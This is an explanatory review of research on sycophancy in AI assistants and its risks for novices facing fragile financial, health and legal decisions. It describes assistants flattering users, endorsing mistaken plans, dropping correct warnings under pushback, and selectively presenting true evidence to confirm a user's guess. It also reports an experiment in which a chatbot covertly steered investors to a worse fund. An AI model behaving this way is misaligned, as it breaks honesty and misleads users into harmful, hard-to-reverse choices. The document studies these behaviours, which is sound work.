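# Agreeable AI assistants and risky decisions by inexperienced or young users

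## What agreeable assistants do, and why inexperience matters

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. People use them for homework and recipes, and for advice on investments, symptoms and legal disputes. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant. Users who know the subject will often notice this and discount it, but inexperienced users are much less able to, so the worry centres on those who face decisions that could go badly wrong.

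### The forms of sycophancy

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* Of these, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but the experts differed widely over which behaviours count as sycophancy.

Suppose a user writes that shares in big companies always recover within a year, so she is going to put all her savings into one such company. The assistant can agree with the false claim about recovery, endorse the plan, or flatter her, for example by praising her investor's instinct. It can also give way under pushback, which means a user's objection to the assistant's first answer. In that case, it raises the right objection but drops it as soon as she says she doesn't see the problem.

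An assistant can also go along with a mistake by not mentioning it, which is easy to miss. Suppose she asks only which broker charges the lowest fees, mentioning her theory of recovery in passing, and the assistant compares brokers. Nothing in the reply is false, but it doesn't challenge the mistake on which her whole plan rests. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement with factual errors and only 11 with this kind of silence.

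Results depend heavily on which form of sycophancy a test measures. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in open-ended advice, ranks Gemini as the least. For decisions, endorsement is probably the form that matters most. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models affirmed users' actions 49–51% more often than humans did. People often ask for advice because they want an outside view, and Cheng (2025) warns that unwarranted affirmation can make them feel that their position has earned approval, whatever its merits.

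The kind of validation that matters for decisions is endorsement of the user's plan, action or view. It is separate from sympathy with the user's feelings, and a reply can offer either without the other. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team lead who is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects the delay was deliberate and wants help with a complaint. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and points out that a missed deadline does not show that the delay was deliberate. A sycophantic reply accepts the accusation, while a cold one corrects it but ignores the team lead's feelings.

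FIGS scores sycophancy and failures of empathy separately, over ten-turn conversations in which a simulated user keeps pressing. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra to put accuracy first, its rate of sycophantic failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its rate of empathy failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A third set of instructions, which asked for both firmness and warmth, reduced sycophantic failures to 8.2% without making the replies colder than they were originally. The researchers tuned those instructions against their own scoring rules, so the result shows only that the combination is possible.

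Users may find it hard to tell sycophancy from empathy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read and rated conversations with chatbots, and the chatbots they found more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic to them. Warmth is therefore a poor sign of whether an assistant has examined a user's plan.

### How training can reward agreement

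Preference training adjusts a model to give answers that people, or models of people's ratings, score highly. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. They usually model the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ as σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is an answer's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Finally, they train the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

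Agreement is not an explicit part of this procedure, but it can enter through the raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard kind of preference training. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher reward. Agreement with a user's mistake then increases exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) across the starting model's answers.

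Suppose, for illustration, that raters prefer an answer that agrees with a mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The fitted scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model agrees with the mistake 30% of the time, and all answers of the same kind get the same score, training with β = 1 raises that figure to 39%. Training with β = 3 raises it to 59%, so the raters' mild preference becomes the assistant's usual behaviour.

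Raters may favor agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception and mark the correction as wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Timing also plays a part. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that ratings capture how an answer feels at the end of a turn, whereas users may not regret a bad decision until weeks later.

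Shapira and colleagues took prompts that contained a user's error, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the rest. So preference training can increase or decrease agreement, and on most of these prompts it favoured the correction.

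Some sycophancy starts before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from base model to finished release, on multiple-choice questions. Even the base models shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt contained a claim in its favour. But they mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every later version dropped them more often. This habit of giving way was already present after fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference step, and in one family of models the preference step reduced it. The models were far smaller than the leading assistants and answered with single letters, so the finding may not carry over. Still, it suggests that cleaning up the preference ratings would leave part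 of the problem in place.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

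The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it.

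So user approval had helped cause the fault and then served as evidence that there was none. A thumbs-up button also clearly fits the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect, because the person who asked the question grades the answer. A user who doesn't know that a plan is bad has no reason to mark down the assistant for approving it.

### Whether newer models agree less

Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had the problem and that there was no easy fix. Since then, assistants have improved on particular tests, but there is little sign that the problem has declined overall.

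*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models as of September 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann sent each model 60 standard opening messages, each from a user who leaned one way on a decision. They then counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. Every model gave more support than opposition on average. The slant has shown no significant trend since 2024 (an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year).

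Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm everyday choices with a bare yes or no. Older models tended to agree more when the question ended in "right?" than when it was neutral, while newer ones tended to agree less. This difference depended on the wording of the neutral question, and it vanished when the user stated the same preference plainly. Saying "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" about a cat's name raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models seem to resist a particular phrasing. Parikh notes that a model could pass a fixed test of this kind and still give way to a user who sounds unsure.

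Newer models can also be more sycophantic than older ones in the same family. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored three generations of Gemini from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic) on prompts that invited flattery or false agreement. Without special instructions, the average rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5. Across all the instructions tested, the best 3.0 model scored 1.42, about the same as an earlier 2.0 model (1.43). This is weaker evidence than the two larger comparisons, because one of the Gemini models did the scoring and the human check relied mostly on Keough and relatives.

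Recent models are still often sycophantic under pressure. In the FIGS conversations, eight of them, given no special instructions, behaved sycophantically in between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of cases. Those rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and preferred ones on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight, had already failed. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* also reports that sycophancy can differ between a company's consumer app and the programming interface that researchers usually test.

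### Why novices are exposed

A novice is someone of any age with little knowledge or experience of the subject. Much of the case that novices are especially at risk from agreeable assistants is inferred from how assistants behave.

Novices build mistaken premises into their questions, and the small models that Yao and colleagues studied moved towards a wrong answer even when the prompt only listed it as an option. Listing the answer had at least half the effect of attributing it to a professor. Novices also leave out decisive facts, because knowing which facts are decisive is a large part of expertise. Someone who asks whether to take a painkiller may not think to mention a blood thinner. If the assistant accepts the question as it stands, its reply can be accurate in general but dangerous for that person.

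The novice then gets an answer they can't check. They may be tempted to judge it by its fluency instead, but assistants write just as fluently when they are wrong. This can lead to over-reliance, which means following advice that is wrong or does not fit one's case.

The risk grows when the user objects to an answer. An expert who objects usually has a reason, but a novice may object only because a correct warning is unwelcome or sounds odd, and an assistant that yields to bare disagreement will withdraw the warning. In most of the trained models that Yao and colleagues tested, an objection that named another answer overturned firmly held answers nearly as often as shaky ones. Sounding unsure may not protect the user either. Under the main wording in Parikh's study, a suggestion that ended in "maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than one that ended in "right?". Some of that gap may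 reflect a reasonable reading of "maybe", but novices presumably do write this tentatively.

Youth and inexperience are different, though easily confused. A 50-year-old who has just inherited money can be a novice investor, and a 17-year-old can be an expert programmer. Adolescence may bring added risks because of how teenagers weigh reward and danger, even when they know the subject well. Inexperience with assistants is also distinct from inexperience with the subject of a decision. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI less than weekly moved less from their initial leaning after talking to the assistant, which fits the idea that newcomers make less allowance for its slant. Those people may have known plenty about the decisions they faced.

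### Fragile plans

How much this matters depends on the plan. Someone who overpays slightly for a phone on an assistant's advice loses a little money and learns something. A plan is fragile if a single mistaken assumption leads to a large loss that is hard to reverse.

- **Investing:** A man borrows against his house to buy shares, assuming that he can sell at a profit before he has to repay the loan. If the price falls first, he may lose the house.
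- **Health:** A woman with epilepsy stops taking her tablets because she has gone a year without a seizure. She assumes that the illness has passed, when the tablets may be what prevented the seizures, and the next one could come while she is driving.
- **Law:** A dismissed worker puts off filing a claim while the former employer negotiates, assuming that the talks stop the clock. If they don't, the right to sue may expire however strong the case was.

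Each plan sounds sensible to someone who shares the assumption, so general encouragement does harm here that it would not do elsewhere. One FIGS rule roughly addresses this by requiring recommendations to take account of their consequences and whether the user could reverse them. Yet the models failed about as often in scenarios with serious or irreversible stakes as in trivial ones. The simulated users also pressed harder in the serious scenarios, so the models may have become somewhat firmer as the stakes rose, and the extra pressure may have cancelled this out.

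## Theory: how agreement changes what a person believes

An assistant's approval does harm when it persuades someone to act on a bad plan they would otherwise have dropped. The more often an assistant approves bad plans as well as good ones, the less its approval should sway a person. Theorists have mostly asked what happens to users who give approval too much or too little weight, and whether users who weigh it correctly are safe.

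### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A woman believes there is a 0.60 probability that her plan is sound, and she will act on it if that probability rises above 0.75. She asks an adviser, who answers "sound" or "unsound". An honest adviser answers "sound" for 90% of sound plans and, by mistake, for 30% of unsound ones. An agreeable adviser answers "sound" for 95% of sound plans and 85% of unsound ones.

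Her adviser is the agreeable one, and the answer is "sound". Bayes' rule divides the probability that a plan is sound and wins approval by the probability that any plan wins approval. If she takes the adviser for an honest one, she calculates:

(0.60 × 0.90) / (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

So she acts. If she knows how agreeable the adviser is, she calculates:

(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.85) = 0.57 / 0.91 ≈ 0.63

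This time she doesn't act.

A vague suspicion of flattery may not be enough to stop her. Suppose she still assumes that the adviser approves 90% of sound plans, but raises her estimate for unsound plans from 30% to 40%. Her probability that the plan is sound is then 0.77, and she still acts. She holds back only if her estimate for unsound plans is 45% or more.

Even a user who correctly discounts an agreeable adviser's approval learns almost nothing from it, whereas she would have learned a good deal from an honest adviser's. She avoids the bad plans, but she also passes up the good ones that an honest adviser would have helped her to recognise.

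If she believes the adviser is honest, asking again makes matters worse, because she counts a second "sound" as new evidence and her confidence rises from 0.82 to 0.93.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

Assistants also give facts and examples, which can mislead even when they are all true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats a sycophantic assistant as one that supplies the evidence a user would expect to see if her guess were right.

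In the model, a user sees some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h|d₀). She then picks one hypothesis, h*, at random according to these probabilities and tells the assistant. An unbiased assistant ignores h* and gives her data from the real process. As the data accumulate, her belief settles on the hypothesis that predicts them best, which is the true one if she is considering it. A sycophantic assistant instead draws its data from p(d|h*), the distribution expected if h* were true. She treats these data as evidence about the world, so her belief settles on h*, which she chose based only on d₀.

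Across many such users, the average belief stays the same. The chance that the assistant supplies data d, averaged over the guesses h* that users might voice, is the sum of p(d|h*)p(h*|d₀) over all h*. That sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule when the user updates, so the two cancel and leave p(h|d₀), the belief she started with. Suppose 100 people each think a plan is 60% likely to be sound. After long conversations, about 60 will be nearly certain that it is sound and about 40 nearly certain that it isn't, regardless of whether it actually is.

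The users' only mistake is about where the data come from, so this result doesn't require wishful thinking or confirmation bias. However, the average belief stays the same only because users voice each guess with a probability equal to their confidence in it. If all 100 people instead voiced the guess they thought more likely, all 100 would become convinced that the plan was sound. The unwarranted confidence appears in both versions, so it is a more robust prediction than the unchanged average.

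Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. They usually test sequences that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers rising by two", and so miss that the real rule is broader. In the new version, all three numbers had to be even, and an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the sequences. Over three rounds, 557 people stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The researchers varied the assistant's instructions.

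| Condition | Sequences the assistant gave | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | The assistant's own choice, with instructions to praise and validate | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
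| Default | The assistant's own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming condition and 5.4 in the default one. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming condition and by 56.8 in the random one. Much of the fall in the random condition was warranted, since seven in ten people there still had the wrong rule.

The gap between the default and random conditions is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that contradiction helps is weaker, because the disconfirming condition only narrowly beat the default one, and its lead over the confirming condition could be due to chance. A sequence such as 2-8-14 refutes "rising by two" but still suggests "rising in equal steps", which may be why unselected examples worked better. If so, an assistant that argues with its user is a poor substitute for one that gives a fair sample of the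 evidence.

People with the flattering assistant did no worse than those with the default one, so praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. Rathje and colleagues also found that one-sided facts accounted for most of the rise in people's certainty, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. PsyPost describes their experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average*.

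The puzzle was abstract, participants had little at stake, and the median participant finished in under six minutes. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of people in the random condition giving no final confidence rating, against 1.8% in the confirming condition. Batista and Griffiths add that the default assistant may have treated a stated guess as a request to check it. That would make its behaviour less like flattery, though the user would be no better informed.

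### The argument that users can discount flattery

The users in that model don't know that the assistant is biased, but in an appendix Conlon and Schwardmann work out what happens if they do. Two users lean in opposite directions on a decision. The assistant has an honest but imperfect estimate of the right answer, and shifts it by β towards whatever each user already favours. Each user knows the typical shift, β̄, and subtracts it from the advice, then takes a weighted average of the result and her starting view.

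Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one investor leans towards putting 80% of her savings into shares and another leans towards 20%. The assistant's honest estimate is 50%, but it shifts its advice 10 points towards each investor's view, so it suggests 60% to the first and 40% to the second. Both investors give the advice equal weight with their own view. If they correct for the shift, they end at 65% and 35%, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 30. If they take the advice at face value, they end at 70% and 30%, and the gap shrinks only to 40.

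In general, if two users with opposite leanings start a distance Δμ apart and give the advice weight w, the gap between them changes by w[2(β − β̄) − Δμ], where β is the assistant's actual shift towards each user's leaning and β̄ is the shift they expect. A shift that users fully expect has no effect on the gap, whatever its size. Naive users underestimate the shift, so the excess moves them back towards their own leanings and they converge less. The model fits Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which talking to a sycophantic assistant brought opposite-leaning people's decisions closer together. But they offer the model as an explanation of those results, so the results aren't an independent test of it.

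The model is reassuring partly because its adviser gives a shifted estimate, and a user who knows the size of the shift can subtract it to recover the honest one. The woman in the first example can't do this, because her adviser gives the same answer to most good plans and most bad ones. Even the naive investor moves towards the middle, because the assistant suggested 60% when she favoured 80%. If it had only told her that 80% was a great idea, she would have had no lower figure to move towards. Real replies fall between these cases, since they often mix approval with some facts and objections. The discounting argument is weaker the less information a reply contains beyond its verdict.

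### Whether knowing about sycophancy is enough

Conlon and Schwardmann cite *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) only for the worry that flattery drives people to extremes. But Chandra and colleagues also simulate a user who knows the chatbot may be flattering her, which bears directly on the discounting argument.

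Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who is trying to decide between two possibilities, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out considering them equally likely. In each round she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth 60% of the time. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the claim is false. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100%, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false possibility.

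A user talking to an impartial chatbot almost never became certain of something false. A naive user, who assumed every reply was impartial, did so more often even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention.

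The informed user starts without knowing how sycophantic the chatbot is and works it out from the replies while learning about the question. She did much better than the naive user at every setting. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still reached false certainty more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she recognised the constant flattery and stopped trusting the replies. A chatbot limited to true evidence misled her more than one that could invent it, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

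Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result from economics. A prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what evidence to produce, even when the judge fully understands the strategy.

This rebuts the claim that an informed user is safe, but not the claim that she is right on average. Conlon and Schwardmann's result concerns the average, whereas Chandra and colleagues count the conversations that go badly wrong. Bayes' rule implies that such conversations are rare for an informed user. If she starts at even odds and correctly understands how the assistant works, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. In theory, then, discounting the assistant's agreement removes most of the danger. The remaining danger matters mainly because so many people use assistants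 and some of their plans are fragile.

People may fall well short of this ideal user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A stronger version added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. Neither reliably changed how right people felt they were, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

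The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the warnings. People who saw either warning felt slightly less in the right, by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, and the margins of error extend to about 0.2, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. The study also had no group with a neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much influence a warning could have removed. Still, knowing that an adviser flatters is clearly different from correcting for it. The warnings didn't include how often the chatbot approved of bad behaviour, which is needed to apply Bayes' rule. They also left people feeling just as understood and validated as before, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work partly through such feelings, which the Bayesian models leave out.

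### What the models imply for novices

Someone new to assistants may underestimate their slant, whereas someone new to the subject has a vaguer starting view and, in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, gives the advice more weight. If the investor who leans towards 80% is new to the subject, she might give the advice a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5. She then ends at 56% if she discounts correctly and at 64% if she takes the advice at face value. The slant raises her estimate by 8 points, compared with 5 for the more confident investor. But in both cases she ends closer to the honest estimate of 50% than the confident investor did. Novices can therefore gain the most from an assistant's information, although a slant they don't notice also shifts their estimates the most.

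Batista and Griffiths' model gives a more pessimistic prediction. A sycophantic assistant makes the user more confident in her initial guess, so the harm depends on how good that guess was. Extra confidence may do little damage when the user is an expert, because an expert's first guess is often roughly right. A novice is more often wrong, and the assistant removes the doubt that might have led her to ask someone else.

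Both predictions depend on what users believe about the assistant, and there is some evidence that they misjudge it. In the experiments that PsyPost describes, people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users could in principle learn from experience that an assistant agrees too readily, but only if they find out which of the plans it approved were bad. A novice may not find out for years that an investment was bad, and may then blame the market rather than the assistant.

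The slant toward agreement also varies, which makes it harder for users to learn. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models agreed more when users stated a view with greater certainty, and less on medical and mental health topics than on hobbies and relationships. But Parikh's tentative questions drew more agreement than confident ones, so the effect of sounding sure seems to depend on the phrasing. Someone who has learned how much to discount an assistant's praise for a poem can't safely discount its view of a lawsuit by the same amount.

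Users can also protect themselves by checking answers elsewhere, but how well this works depends on which answers they check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to seem as reliable on a user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. If the user checks all answers equally often, the company does best by making them bolder than the evidence warrants, because a well-informed source departs further from what people already expect. If the user checks surprising answers often enough relative to expected ones, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic, even if no one enjoys agreement, because the user is less likely to check answers that agree with her.

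Cheng and Reshidi assume the checking habit, so researchers still need to test whether people have it. Novices seem especially likely to, because they may have little besides surprise to go on when deciding whether to check an answer. The discounting argument also needs testing. Researchers could ask novices and experts how often they think an assistant approves bad plans, and compare their estimates with the real rate and with what they then do. In the first example, any estimate below 45% would have led the woman to act on approval that gave her almost no information.

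## Experiments in which people decide after talking to an assistant

Theory doesn't establish how much an assistant's agreement changes people's decisions. Experimenters can measure this by randomly assigning people to different assistants and comparing their decisions. Testing an agreeable assistant against a critical one shows how much the agreement matters, but finding out whether people would have decided better without an assistant requires a group that doesn't use one.

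### Agreement compared with criticism

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how readily assistants take a user's side in a quarrel after hearing only the user's account. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, the assistants affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

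Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

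People who discussed a real conflict with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends than those who talked to the critical one. The differences were larger for imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for making amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had talked to the critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the agreeable one.

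Yet participants rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted them more and said they were about 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. When the researchers told participants that a reply came from an AI system instead of a person, they trusted it less but shifted their views just as far. Ibrahim and colleagues' warning labels had much the same effect.

The main limit of these experiments is that they had no neutral comparison group. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often took them for approval, so everyone in the main experiments got either endorsement or criticism. It is therefore unclear whether endorsement made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite. In the live chats, participants' average rating of how much they were in the right was about 5.2 with the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. People who had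 consulted nobody might have averaged either figure or something in between.

In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they also asked for ambiguous and relatively low-stakes conflicts, partly to leave room for beliefs to change and partly to spare participants distress. People who have already made up their minds may be harder to persuade.

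The live chats had no answer key, so nobody can say which of those participants were in the right. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had novices repair faulty machine-learning programs, a task with a measurable result. The 24 participants were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were far from fluent. Each student worked on two programs, one that predicted incomes and one that judged wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors, and students had 10–15 minutes to improve it.

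Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other. Both ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model, which had been given the planted errors, sent the chatbot a list of the student's likely misconceptions. The agreeable chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic. The corrective one had no instructions to agree or to correct, but it tended to correct the misconceptions because it had the list.

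With the corrective chatbot, students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions. With the agreeable one, they averaged 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement, and some made the program worse.

The students asked misconceived questions at similar rates with both chatbots and relied on the answers about equally often. But the agreeable chatbot tended to confirm their mistakes, so over-reliance took up 47% of their working time, compared with 3% with the corrective one. One student asked a misconceived question, received irrelevant code, took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

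Students also judged 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, and rated their confidence. Beliefs that were wrong at the start improved with the corrective chatbot but not with the agreeable one. The number of statements students got right didn't clearly differ between the chatbots, so the corrective chatbot mainly improved how well students' confidence matched their accuracy.

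When the researchers asked how the two chatbots differed, 17 of the 24 students (71%) mentioned nothing related to sycophancy. Twelve of these had noticed no difference, and five mentioned other things, such as formatting or tone. Students rated the chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. One student blamed a poor result with the agreeable chatbot on having asked uninformed questions. Novices can easily blame themselves in this way instead of the chatbot.

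The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between chatbots that people would see in ordinary use. Ordinary assistants don't receive a list of the user's misconceptions, and the researchers encouraged students to open with their own theories about what was wrong. In pilot sessions, the chatbots behaved much more alike when students simply asked what was wrong with the code. So novices may protect themselves somewhat by asking an open question before they give their own view. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the experiment included only 24 students, all from one university.

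### An assistant compared with none

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between a savings account and a share fund, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. One group then decided straight away, without an assistant, while the others talked for about three minutes to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT. Another had extra instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

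Even the ordinary version was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. But it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together (a measure of how widely choices usually spread). Without a chatbot, the two sides were about one standard deviation apart, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 specialist researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen.

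With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations favoured the participant's leaning, and the gap was about as wide as it was without a chatbot. More sycophancy therefore kept people closer to where they had started. The balance of arguments predicted this better than flattery did.

Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement, because the right answer may lie at one end. But on the decisions that had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. People also moved closer together when their conversations contained more facts. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that the chatbot helped by telling people things they hadn't known or considered.

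An assistant's information can also lead people to worse choices. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how far a chatbot could steer investors towards a better or a worse fund. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much to invest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

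Both funds grow at the same rate, so the fees alone determine which one pays more. For someone who invests 45 units a period, each payment is worth (45 − 2) × 0.91 ≈ 39.1 units in Fund A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 ≈ 37.8 units in Fund B, after fees and before any growth. For someone who invests all 100 units, the figures are 89.2 for Fund A and 91.2 for Fund B. Fund B becomes the better choice at 67 units. Because the better fund for a given investor doesn't depend on how the index performs, the researchers could tell for certain who had chosen the worse fund.

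The researchers told a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, picked at random, and didn't tell the investors about this instruction. When the researchers simply asked the model which fund was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who did so after advice.

| Adviser | When the adviser promoted the better fund | When the adviser promoted the worse fund |
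|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Lay advisers | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. The chatbot influenced them just as much as the neutral chatbot influenced other investors. The human advisers earned a commission if the investor picked the fund they were promoting, yet lay advisers were clearly less persuasive than the chatbot. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

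This chatbot promoted its assigned fund whatever the investor thought, so it wasn't sycophantic. The result is still relevant to sycophancy, because an assistant that backs a user's mistaken preference also argues for the worse option. But at the index's average growth, the wrong fund cost investors less than 10p, so they may have seen little reason to check what the chatbot told them.

### Reconciling the results

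Cheng and colleagues concluded that sycophantic AI distorts people's judgement, while Conlon and Schwardmann concluded that today's AI advice tends to improve it. The findings are compatible, mainly because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one. Conlon and Schwardmann's closest equivalent was a comparison between their two chatbots, where more agreement also kept people closer to their initial view. They also compared using a chatbot with using none, and those results suggest that a mildly sycophantic assistant can still be better than no assistant.

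Research on politics fits this account. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on attitudes to four polarised issues, although models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes shifted those attitudes.

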